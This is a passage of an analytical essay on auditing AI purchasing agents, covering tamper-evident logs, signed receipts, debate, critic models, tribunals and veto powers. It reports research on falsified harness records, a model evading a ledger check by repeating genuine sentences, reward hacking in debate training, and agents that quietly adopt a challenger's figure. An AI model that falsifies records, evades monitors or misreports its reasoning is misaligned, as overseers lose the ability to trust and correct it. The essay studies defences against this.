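The remedy is a second record that the harness does not write. Dai and colleagues placed one logging program between the harness and the model, and another where the harness starts processes and changes files. They compared the resulting ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

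In a harder test, the rules of comparison were fixed before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or altered entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. Models that read the records without a ledger did worse. The best of them noticed about half of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the untouched records in that test.

An attacker who knew the rules could still get around them. A model given the rules and the ledger failed in all 65 attempts to add newly written text unnoticed, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A small repair stopped the repeated-sentence attack but caused 2 false alarms on 21 clean records from one harness. The tests covered only fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, so they could have missed problems that would appear with a purchasing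 agent that runs for weeks.

The hospital already has records of parts of the glove order that don't come from the agent. Its bank lists the payments, its mail server lists the messages that reached the agent, and its warehouse records when the boxes came in. The hospital could also ask its suppliers to refuse any order without a number from the recorder, which would make an unrecorded order hard to place. No outsider can confirm which options the agent considered, so that part of the record will always depend on the agent or its harness.

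### Receipts from the other side

Figuera proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key. The service would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publish the encrypted receipt in a public log. A receipt from B for its quotation would stop the agent from later claiming that only A had made an offer.

The cryptography takes little time or storage. On Figuera's laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, and each receipt occupied 467 bytes. The test used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include sending receipts to a real one. The second writer in *Hearsay* uses more storage. Its ledger needed 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because it kept every rewritten copy of some files.

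Getting services to issue receipts is harder. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, since services gain nothing from signing. An agent can also leave no receipts by avoiding the services that issue them. Suppliers have a stake in what the receipts say, too. After a late delivery, supplier A would benefit from a receipt saying that it had warned the agent in time.

Other proposals secure the operator's own log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes several, including a draft internet standard that combines a hash chain with optional signatures. Such a log makes later changes visible, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's systems.

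### Two versions of one log

A dishonest recorder could keep two logs, showing the hospital one that includes the strike notice and the tribunal one that doesn't. Each log has a valid signed root and correctly extends the previous day's version, so neither reader notices anything wrong. The hospital and the tribunal discover the deception only when they compare roots.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, therefore, everyone who submits an entry passes the signed root they receive to independent auditors. The auditors exchange roots and demand proof that one log extends the other. This works only if at least one auditor is honest. Another solution is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's method since 1995, and *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of Surety's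 hash printed in the *New York Times*.

Outside witnesses can do this faster than a newspaper. Before countersigning a new root, each witness checks that the log has only grown since the last root it signed. Suppose a root needs signatures from four of five witnesses. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The hospital has to choose witnesses that are unlikely to collude, which rules out five servers run by the agent's developer.

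Haber and Stornetta also found a way to keep a forger from choosing witnesses who would collude. The document's hash selects, effectively at random, the people who must sign it. If half of all witnesses are corrupt and a document needs 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of the document to get 40 corrupt witnesses.

Witnesses can vouch only for entries that reach the log. Certificate Transparency covers part of this gap by giving anyone who submits a certificate a signed promise to include it within a set time. If the certificate never appears, the promise proves that the log should have included it. The mail server could collect similar promises for the messages it passes to the recorder, so it would have evidence if a strike notice went missing.

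### Signing the reasons before the outcome

Suppose the judge waits until the gloves have arrived late to ask the agent how likely it had thought a delay was. Any answer below 7.5 per cent makes supplier A the right choice, so the agent can say 5 per cent. *AgentCity*'s fingerprint of the record would not prevent this if the agent wrote its forecast after the late delivery but before the evaluation. The recorder has to record the forecast before the order goes out.

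An agent could still sign a forecast of 5 per cent every time, but signed forecasts can be checked against what happened. If the agent forecasts a 5 per cent risk of lateness for each of 100 orders, about five should be late. If twenty are, its forecasts were far too low, and the judge has reason to doubt the next one. This test doesn't work on forecasts made up afterwards, because the agent can fit them to the deliveries.

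A hospital that doesn't want suppliers to see its forecasts yet can publish only the hashes and disclose the forecasts later. It has to hash each forecast together with a long random number. Otherwise a supplier could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

The recorder must also accept only one forecast per order and eventually disclose every forecast. If the agent could deposit two hashes, one for a 2 per cent risk and one for a 40 per cent risk, it could reveal whichever looked better after the delivery. The delivery date should come from the warehouse, because an agent that supplies both the forecast and the outcome could adjust the outcome.

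Even a reason signed in time may not be why the agent made its choice. The agent could attach "A is cheaper even allowing for delays" to every order. The judge can test that explanation against the agent's other orders. If A's deliveries get worse and the agent keeps buying from A for the same stated reason, that reason probably didn't drive its choices.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. *When the agent becomes a witness* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) explains that providers must keep the logs, and that organisations that use these systems must keep them for at least six months. None of these duties applies yet. According to Zhao, an amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI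 in regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, and an agent that buys gloves probably doesn't qualify.

Even where the duty applies, it requires much less than a tribunal needs. Zhao observes that the logging article does not specify which records would settle a given claim, and *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that it does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. Six months of records may also be too few. A hospital that places ten orders a week would have about 260 on file, far fewer than the 1,000 used earlier to estimate regret.

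### Privacy and well-kept falsehoods

A log that nobody can alter is a problem when it contains personal data. The agent might receive a message naming a patient whose operation depends on the gloves, and the hospital may later have to erase that message. The usual solution is to store the message encrypted outside the log and put only its hash in the chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, the operator can clear the encrypted contents without breaking the chain. The hash should include a random number that the hospital erases along with the message, so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about the message's contents.

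Crosby and Wallach's tree can also limit what the operator erases. Whoever submits an entry can mark it as important, and the tree carries the mark up to the root. The operator can then prove that a deleted branch contained no marked entries.

Once a message is erased, the judge can see that it existed but not whether it mentioned a strike. Even with the encryption in Figuera's design, anyone can see which service signed a receipt, and a competitor might learn something from that.

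A more basic objection is that signatures give false statements undeserved authority. The models that Dai and colleagues tested overestimated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. People may make a similar mistake when a record comes with a valid signature and a neat chain of hashes.

The choice of what to log can also mislead, even if every entry is true. ComplexDiscovery's tutorial tests the claim that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence, and concludes more modestly that someone designed the log and an investigation has to examine that design. A log that records the manager's name and the time of approval, but not how long the order was on the screen, can't show whether the manager read the order.

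A signed falsehood is still easier to expose than an unsigned one. If the record states that the agent saw no strike notice, and the mail server shows that the agent opened one the day before, nobody can rewrite the entry to match without detection. But someone has to compare the two, and the mail server's records have to survive until then.

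## The judge: critic models, panels and hearings

The judge compares the agent's record with the mail server's. A hospital could set up the judge in at least five ways, which differ in what the judge receives and what it can find out for itself.

| Kind | Takes in | Gives out | On the glove order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | The decision and the file that comes with it | A number or a preference | "4 out of 10" |
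| Critic model | The same | A list of faults for someone else to weigh | "The agent ignored a strike notice" |
| Evidence-gathering judge | The file, plus whatever the judge looks up or tests | A verdict based on those findings | Searches the mail server for the notice, then rules |
| Panel | The separate verdicts of several judges | One combined verdict, often by majority | Two of three models find a mistake |
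| Hearing | Arguments from opposing sides, often with the file | A ruling for one side | One side defends buying from A, the other attacks it |

The judge that gathers evidence has the newest name, "Agent-as-a-Judge". *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a judge that, before ruling, obtains evidence, tests a particular point, or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and then uses the result in its verdict. A program that always looks up the delivery date can qualify, but calling a model "prosecutor", asking it more often or taking a vote is not enough.

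The definition matters because only a judge that looks beyond the supplied file can find a strike notice that the recorder left out. You et al. compared five evidence-gathering judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test which answer a judge prefers, so they are a poor measure of how well it finds missing evidence.

### Critics that name faults

OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries and gave the critiques to people who were looking for flaws. According to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people with this help reported more flaws in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. People edited only 15.3 per cent of the critiques they used, so either the critiques were good or people accepted them without much thought. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help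 humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that making the models larger improved their critiques more than their summaries.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. On code with naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred the critic model's comments to a person's in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

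A judge that believes an invented fault will reject a sound decision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the model under review. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles and defended its answers. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model ruled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also ruled from the defence alone.

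The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

The successful pairings differed from the rest in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked far less once it had a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a hospital can check its own pairing for both traits. It can give the critic and the judge the same old orders, see which classifies them better, and see whether the judge opens the mail server's log when the critic mentions a strike notice. Elasky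 and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

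A debate can save the judge a lot of work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose A has made 256 deliveries. The agent's defender says 10 were late, which is about 4 per cent and makes A the right choice. The opponent says 20 were late, which is 7.8 per cent and just enough to make B the right choice. The judge asks the defender to split its figure between the first 128 deliveries and the last 128, and the defender answers 4 and 6. If the total is false, at least one of those numbers is also false, and the opponent picks that half. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After eight splits, the two sides disagree about a single delivery, and the judge checks one warehouse record instead of 256. If the defender has been honest, that record will support its answer, whichever halves the opponent picked.

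Irving and colleagues explained the advantage by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and finds that very few can be enough.

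These results assume perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. They also require a dispute that can be broken into checkable pieces, such as one over a count of deliveries but not one over the harm from postponing an operation. In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When two competing agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

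*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) pointed out that the debate design depends on telling the truth being easier than lying. It asked whether this holds for claims that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. Later experiments had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues note that debate did best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence, and a judge who already has the full record would gain less.

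Two experiments from October 2026 tested human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about a little-known scientific or technical development, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent). Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is still a low score for a judge, since guessing would have been right half the time.

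Debate helped AI judges less. In one set-up it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no comparable gain.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. They wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to add words, jargon or fallacies, or to exploit the weight people give to what they hear first. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewrites moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). They could help either side, including the one accusing an innocent suspect. The experiment used only four stories. Liu and colleagues also kept only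 rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect.

AI judges can also be swayed by long critiques. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to present criticisms of solutions to a weaker judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault.

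The two sides could also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step and presented the result to a judge. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8. The comparison covered one pair of models. Cooperation would also add a risk in a tribunal, because a defender and an opponent who work together can settle on the same mistake, which a weak judge would be unlikely to notice.

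### Panels

A panel can outvote a judge's occasional errors. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all err on the same cases, the majority is no more accurate than one judge, and the hospital pays three times as much.

AI panels have so far been closer to the second case. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. Letting judges debate lowered accuracy, and no debating group was more accurate than its strongest member working alone.

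In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any method they tried with people. No way of combining AI judges' verdicts improved accuracy significantly, even with larger panels. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than one that started out wrong corrected itself. The reverse was true on diverse panels. A hospital that wants several opinions on an order should therefore collect the verdicts before the judges talk to each other.

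### A tribunal tested against a single judge

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a procedure that they call a Tribunal and compared it with simpler judges. It checks public claims, such as a statement about a country's economy, and works as follows:

1. An advocate and a challenger each read the evidence and put forward findings for or against the claim, with quotations.
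2. A program checks that each quotation really appears in the evidence.
3. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show, and says what each one establishes.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading agrees with the proposer's. It derives the verdict from the admitted findings by a fixed rule, or abstains if there are none.

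In an early comparison, the same small 9-billion-parameter model filled every role in the Tribunal, which could search archived web pages, and also acted alone as a single judge. The Tribunal was right on 47 of the first 100 claims and the judge on 50. On another 100 claims, the Tribunal was right on 36 and the judge on 39. The Tribunal averaged 11.7 model calls per claim on the first set and 13.4 on the second, compared with one for the judge.

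Those differences are too small to show which method is more accurate. The 95 per cent interval runs from 13 points worse to 7 points better on the first set, and from 12 worse to 6 better on the second. The judge was also a poor standard of comparison, because answering "refuted" every time would have been right on 66 claims in the first set and 60 in the second, more than either method.

The Tribunal fell behind mainly because it often reached no verdict. It abstained on 31 claims in the first set and 42 in the second, and failed to finish on another 11 and 8. In the first set, it reached a verdict on 58 claims and was right on 43 of them, while the judge was right on 32. In the second set, it reached a verdict on 50 claims and was right on 28, while the judge was right on 25. The judge was also wrong on all 22 claims where the Tribunal's verdict was wrong in the second set.

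Pavlíček and colleagues then ran a more controlled study on 300 new claims. Every method read the same short set of passages and could not search for more. With the same small model in every role, the results were:

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 1.1 |
| Majority of five readings by that judge | 196 | 5.5 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 3.7 |
| Single judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | 4.8 |

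This time the Tribunal alone was clearly worse than the judge, by 7.3 points (interval 2.0 to 12.7), again because it abstained. It declined to rule on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had got right. When the Tribunal did rule, it was right 78 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the judge. Some of the abstentions were avoidable. One claim was that tourism made up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence gave three figures between 8 and 11 per cent. In one version of the Tribunal, both proposers and the auditor agreed that this refuted the claim, but a rule in the program blocked the finding because the claim did not mention a period.

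The harm an abstention does depends on what the verdict is for. The study counted an abstention as correct only if the right answer was "not enough information". For a tribunal whose verdicts train an agent, declining to rule on a glove order may do less harm than a false finding. But a tribunal that declines to rule on nearly half of all orders will leave many mistakes uncorrected.

The study is too narrow to rule out hearings in general. The advocate and the challenger never answered each other, so it did not test whether argument exposes errors. The models were small, with at most about 33 billion parameters. The claims were public statements rather than an agent's decisions, and for 45 of them the correct verdict was "conflicting evidence", which the Tribunal almost never gives. The study does show that extra roles should have to outperform repeated readings that cost the same. Using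 the Tribunal to overrule the judge did no better than five readings by the judge alone, though it also produced a list of quotations that a person could inspect.

### A hearing with four roles

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, proposes a hearing for judging the quality of computer code. Wahi had tried six times to bring a single AI judge closer to reference scores based on human ratings by rewriting its instructions, and progress stalled. The judge tended to be too generous, which Wahi puts down to one model gathering the facts, weighing them for and against, and ruling, all in one pass. The proposal gives these jobs to four roles:

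- The examiner lists the facts and may not comment on quality.
- The advocate argues for the highest score that the list supports.
- The challenger argues the opposite case. Some of its findings, once verified, put a fixed ceiling on the score. For example, a serious unhandled failure limits the score for robustness to 2 out of 5, however well the advocate argues.
- The adjudicator checks the challenger's findings against the list, and writes its reasons before its scores.

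For the glove order, the examiner would list both quotations, A's past deliveries and every message the agent opened. The advocate would defend the choice of A and the challenger would attack it. A ceiling might prevent an order from counting as sound if the agent had opened a strike notice and ignored it. But a ceiling triggered by late delivery would build outcome bias into the rules.

Nobody has tested this design, and Wahi does not claim that it works. It needs four model calls instead of one, and Wahi warns that debate can make a judge more confident without making it more accurate. In Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal, changing the models that proposed findings made little difference, while changing the auditor altered about twice as many results. If Wahi's hearing behaves similarly, a generous adjudicator could stay generous whatever the challenger says, except where a ceiling applies.

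### Is the judge superfluous?

One objection applies to every AI judge, including a whole hearing:

1. Verdicts improve an agent only if the judge is trustworthy.
2. Making an AI judge trustworthy requires a method for making AI models trustworthy.
3. A method that works on the judge would also work on the agent.
4. So a hospital that has such a method can use it on the agent and does not need the judge, and a hospital without one gains nothing from the judge.

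The first premise is too strong, because a judge that isn't trustworthy can still be useful. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 orders are mistakes, and a judge catches 30 of them but also wrongly condemns 10 good orders. Three quarters of its findings are right, and the hospital learns of 30 mistakes it would otherwise have missed. The benefit shrinks if the 20 missed mistakes are the expensive ones, or if the agent learns to make more of the kind the judge misses.

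The second premise doesn't apply to human judges, whom a hospital can select and train by other means. But people can't read every order, so a human tribunal would probably need AI models to choose its cases. The objection would then apply to those models.

Most of the argument is about the third premise. One reply is that checking a decision can be easier than making it. Kenton and colleagues provide direct evidence, because they used an imperfect judge to train a model that then outperformed the judge. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems by itself, and the model started slightly below that level. After training on the judge's verdicts, the model reached 74.7 per cent when a critic helped the judge and peaked at 72.6 per cent without the critic. With the correct answers in place of a judge, it reached 77.3 per cent.

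Checking is not always easier, though. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with fifteen models, in which a model's accuracy as a checker rose with its own ability to solve the problem, and the errors of stronger models were much harder to detect. In the glove order, the difficulty depends on what the judge has to check. If a critic produces a written offer from a third supplier at 7,000 dollars with guaranteed delivery, the judge only has to confirm that the offer was real and available at the time. Finding that the agent made no mistake is harder, because the judge has to rule out every better option. If the case depends on how likely A was to be late, the judge has to make the same estimate as the agent, with more time but no easier method.

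Another reply is that a judge needs fewer powers. The purchasing agent would be useless if it couldn't spend money and write to suppliers, but a judge can work with read-only access to the records. That restriction makes the judge safer but does not make it accurate. Wahi ran a system in which an AI reviewer with no tools and no memory between rounds approved or rejected proposed changes to another model's instructions. The system logged 13 automatic rejections and reversals, six of which undid changes that the reviewer had approved. One of those six changes had cut the pass rate on a set of tests from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

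The last reply is that the judge's task is narrower. The judge answers the same few questions about every order, so the hospital can test it on hundreds of old orders whose correct verdicts are known. The agent also has to handle situations that nobody thought to test. But a judge can still make odd mistakes on a narrow task. The auditor in Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal only had to say what a quotation established. In a test with the relevant evidence removed, one claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the unrelated passages included one about a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted that passage, the auditor accepted that it exposed the claim as a prank, and the Tribunal ruled the claim refuted.

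The objection therefore holds for a judge that is a copy of the agent, reads the same file and repeats the same estimate. It is weaker when the judge has evidence the agent did not supply, or an easier question to answer than the agent had. The hospital could start by giving the judge access to the mail server and the warehouse records, and add more roles only if they catch mistakes this judge misses.

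## What power the verdict should have

The hospital has to decide what happens when a judge concludes that an order from supplier A is a mistake. It could give the judge any of five powers.

| Power | Effect on the glove order | Cost if the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The agent reads the opinion and decides for itself | The agent may drop a good order |
| Block | The order does not go out | The hospital waits, and may run out |
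| Replace | The hospital buys from B instead | The hospital gets the worse deal |
| Send to a person | A manager decides | The manager's time, and some delay |
| Mark as a lesson | The order stands, but the learner changes the agent | Every later order of the same kind may get worse |

A tribunal can block or replace an order only while the hospital can still cancel it. If the tribunal rules after delivery, it can advise on the next order, refer the case to a manager or mark the case as a lesson.

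Some frameworks combine the power to block a decision with the power to change it. *LAAF* (2026), a scheme for assigning responsibility in language-model applications, defines override authority as the right to refuse, modify or replace an output. *AuthorityLens* (2026) separates these powers by treating a model that must approve an action as an extra party whose consent is required but which gains no power to bring about a different action. A judge that can only block purchases might leave the hospital without gloves, but it can't commit the hospital to a supplier it chose.

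### One opinion under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured the effect of letting a reviewer replace the agent's choice, with the reviewer's opinion held the same. Each task offers seven options, and the choice must satisfy a constraint and should be the best of the options that do.

In the 96 policy tasks, seven invented parties each prefer a different policy. The chosen policy must not be too far from what one protected party wants, and the best permitted policy has the smallest total distance from all seven preferences. In the 96 portfolio tasks, the options are sets of public projects. The chosen set must stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group, and the best permitted set brings the largest public benefit.

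The reviewer saw each task with three different proposals: the correct one, one that broke the constraint, and one that was permitted but not the best. Two open-weight models, which anyone can download, acted as reviewers: Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ali then applied two rules to each written review:

- **Free replacement:** the reviewer's recommendation takes effect whenever a program can read it.
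- **Evidence gate:** the recommendation takes effect only if the review correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the recommended option satisfies it. A program checks both claims against the task's data.

With free replacement, each model turned 85 of the 96 correct policy proposals into worse ones, while the gate kept all 96. Both rules did equally well at finding the best policy when the proposal broke the constraint. The gate prevented only a few improvements, 2 for Qwen and 6 for Mistral, in which free replacement turned a permitted but inferior policy into the best one.

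The loss was much larger on portfolios. The next table gives the percentage of tasks that ended with the best option under the gate, minus the percentage under free replacement.

| Proposal | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Breaks the constraint | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Permitted but not the best | −51.0 | −87.5 |

Some of this follows from the rules themselves, as Ali points out. The gate never changes a correct proposal, so it can't lose there, and it never improves a permitted one, so it can't win there. The experiment shows how large the gains and losses are. To find the overall effect, the hospital also needs to know how often each kind of proposal occurs:

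effect of the gate = sum over the three kinds of proposal of (share of proposals × effect on that kind)

If 80 per cent of proposals are correct, 10 per cent break the constraint and 10 per cent are permitted but not the best, the effect for Qwen on portfolios is 0.8 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 51.0, a gain of about 42 points. If the shares are 20, 10 and 70 per cent, it is 0.2 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.7 × 51.0, a loss of about 24 points. The reviewer and its opinions are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the proposals.

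The formula measures only whether the best option was chosen. The gate also increased how often the final choice satisfied the constraint, by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral on portfolios when the three kinds of proposal were equally common. If breaking the constraint is far worse than missing the best option, the gate can be the right rule even when the formula gives a loss.

The models' own policy proposals were mostly permitted but not the best. Qwen wrote 8 correct proposals, 14 that broke the constraint and 74 that were merely permitted. When a separate call to Qwen reviewed them, free replacement fixed two and spoiled seven, while the gate fixed one and spoiled none. With Mistral in both roles, free replacement fixed six and spoiled four, and the gate left the number of best proposals unchanged.

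The original instructions always required a recommendation, which may have encouraged needless changes. Ali therefore reran 48 of the policy tasks and let the reviewer retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 inferior ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations, but it replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the constraint. Neither model escalated any cases, so giving a reviewer the option to escalate doesn't ensure that it will use it.

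The models were small and compressed to run on one computer, and the tasks were artificial tables with a computable right answer. The rates may be very different for a stronger judge or for real purchases. The gate also works only if someone has written the right constraint.

A hospital could use a gate for orders that exceed a spending limit or go to an unapproved supplier, since a program can check both. But a judge who puts A's risk of delay at 10 per cent is complaining that a permitted order cost 500 dollars more than it should have. Ali's gate would not act on that complaint, although finding such mistakes is much of a regret tribunal's work. If the hospital fixed in advance the cost of a delay and the method of estimating the risk, a program could recheck the judge's arithmetic and the gate could cover these cases too. Where that isn't possible, the judge's opinion should go to the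 agent as advice or to a manager.

### Even advice can do harm

A judge that predicts failure very accurately can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave agents a critic model that predicted during each run whether the run would fail. The critic would rate a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94 per cent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

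On a set of questions that require several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0 per cent of the time alone. Its success rate fell to about 38 per cent when a critic undid its actions, and to between 35 and 37 per cent when the critic gave it warnings. The same critic left another agent, GLM-4.7, at 70.3 per cent in the best setting. In a household simulation where Qwen-3-8B almost always failed, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent.

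Most of the damage on the questions came from interruptions in the first steps, when the critic led the agent to abandon an answer that was already right. For Qwen-3-8B, the critic cut the success rate from 57 to 51 per cent. A simple rule that interrupted equally often did about the same harm, cutting the rate to 49 per cent.

Vasudev and colleagues derive a rule for when intervention helps. Let r be the share of failing runs that it rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. Intervention raises the success rate if

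failure rate > d ÷ (r + d)

In a 50-task trial of the household simulation, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, so the threshold was 82 per cent. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so intervention would rescue about 11 runs in every 100 and ruin about 6.

The same rule shows why a judge can become harmful as the agent improves. Suppose, as before, that 50 of 1,000 orders are mistakes, and the judge catches 30 of them but wrongly flags 10 of the 950 good orders. If each catch fixes an order and each false alarm spoils one, the hospital gains 20 good orders. If the agent improves until only 10 orders in 1,000 are mistakes, the judge fixes about 6 and still spoils about 10.

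Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before turning intervention on. That can work for an agent that fails often, but 50 glove orders would contain only two or three mistakes, too few to estimate how many the judge rescues. The hospital would need a longer trial or a collection of known mistakes.

A reviewer's advice also has more power if the agent gives in to it too easily. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models play an auditor estimating a company's reserves, such as the sum set aside for unpaid bills. Another person then called the estimate too high or too low without offering any evidence. The average estimate moved significantly in nine of the twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting tested when the critic was the partner in charge, and in seven when it was a reviewer from another firm.

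Most of the models resisted the client's finance chief, who had a stake in the answer. When they gave in to a colleague, they usually presented the new figure as their own calculation and did not mention the challenge. If the purchasing agent behaves like this, the judge can in effect replace orders, and the record will show two parties agreeing when there was only one opinion. Wang suggests logging every challenge and telling the agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether that instruction works.

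### A wrong veto and a wrong pass

So far, every mistake has counted the same. In practice, stopping a good order and letting through a bad one can have very different costs. Blocking is worthwhile when

probability of a mistake > cost of a wrong veto ÷ (cost of a wrong veto + cost of a wrong pass)

A single threshold for blocking orders would be wrong for many of them. Suppose that stopping a good order costs the hospital 200 dollars in delay, while letting a bad one through costs 500 dollars more than stopping it. The judge should then block an order when it thinks a mistake is more than 29 per cent likely. If the last box of gloves is nearly empty and a wrong veto would cost 20,000 dollars in postponed operations, the threshold rises to 98 per cent.

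Hospitals already have experience with vetoes on prescriptions. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, describes a trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians. It involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely when taken with it. For one group of doctors, the ordering system blocked the combination unless they certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it. The other group kept the usual system, which relied on pharmacists.

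Doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 per cent of the blocks, compared with 13.5 per cent of alerts in the other group. But the ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received a necessary drug too late, though none came to harm. The trial's measure of success could not reveal this problem, because it counted a doctor giving up on a necessary prescription as a success.

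Blocks and warnings on prescriptions usually help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, found a benefit in almost all of them, and mentioned the Pennsylvania delays as an exception. But doctors who see too many warnings begin to ignore them. A hospital that lets a judge block glove orders should count the good orders the judge stops as well as the bad ones.

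### Sending the decision to someone else

If the judge is unsure, it can pass the case to a manager. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75 per cent. If ten minutes of a manager's time cost 50 dollars and a bad order costs 500, it is 90 per cent. A judge can use the same calculation to decide whether to rule or refer.

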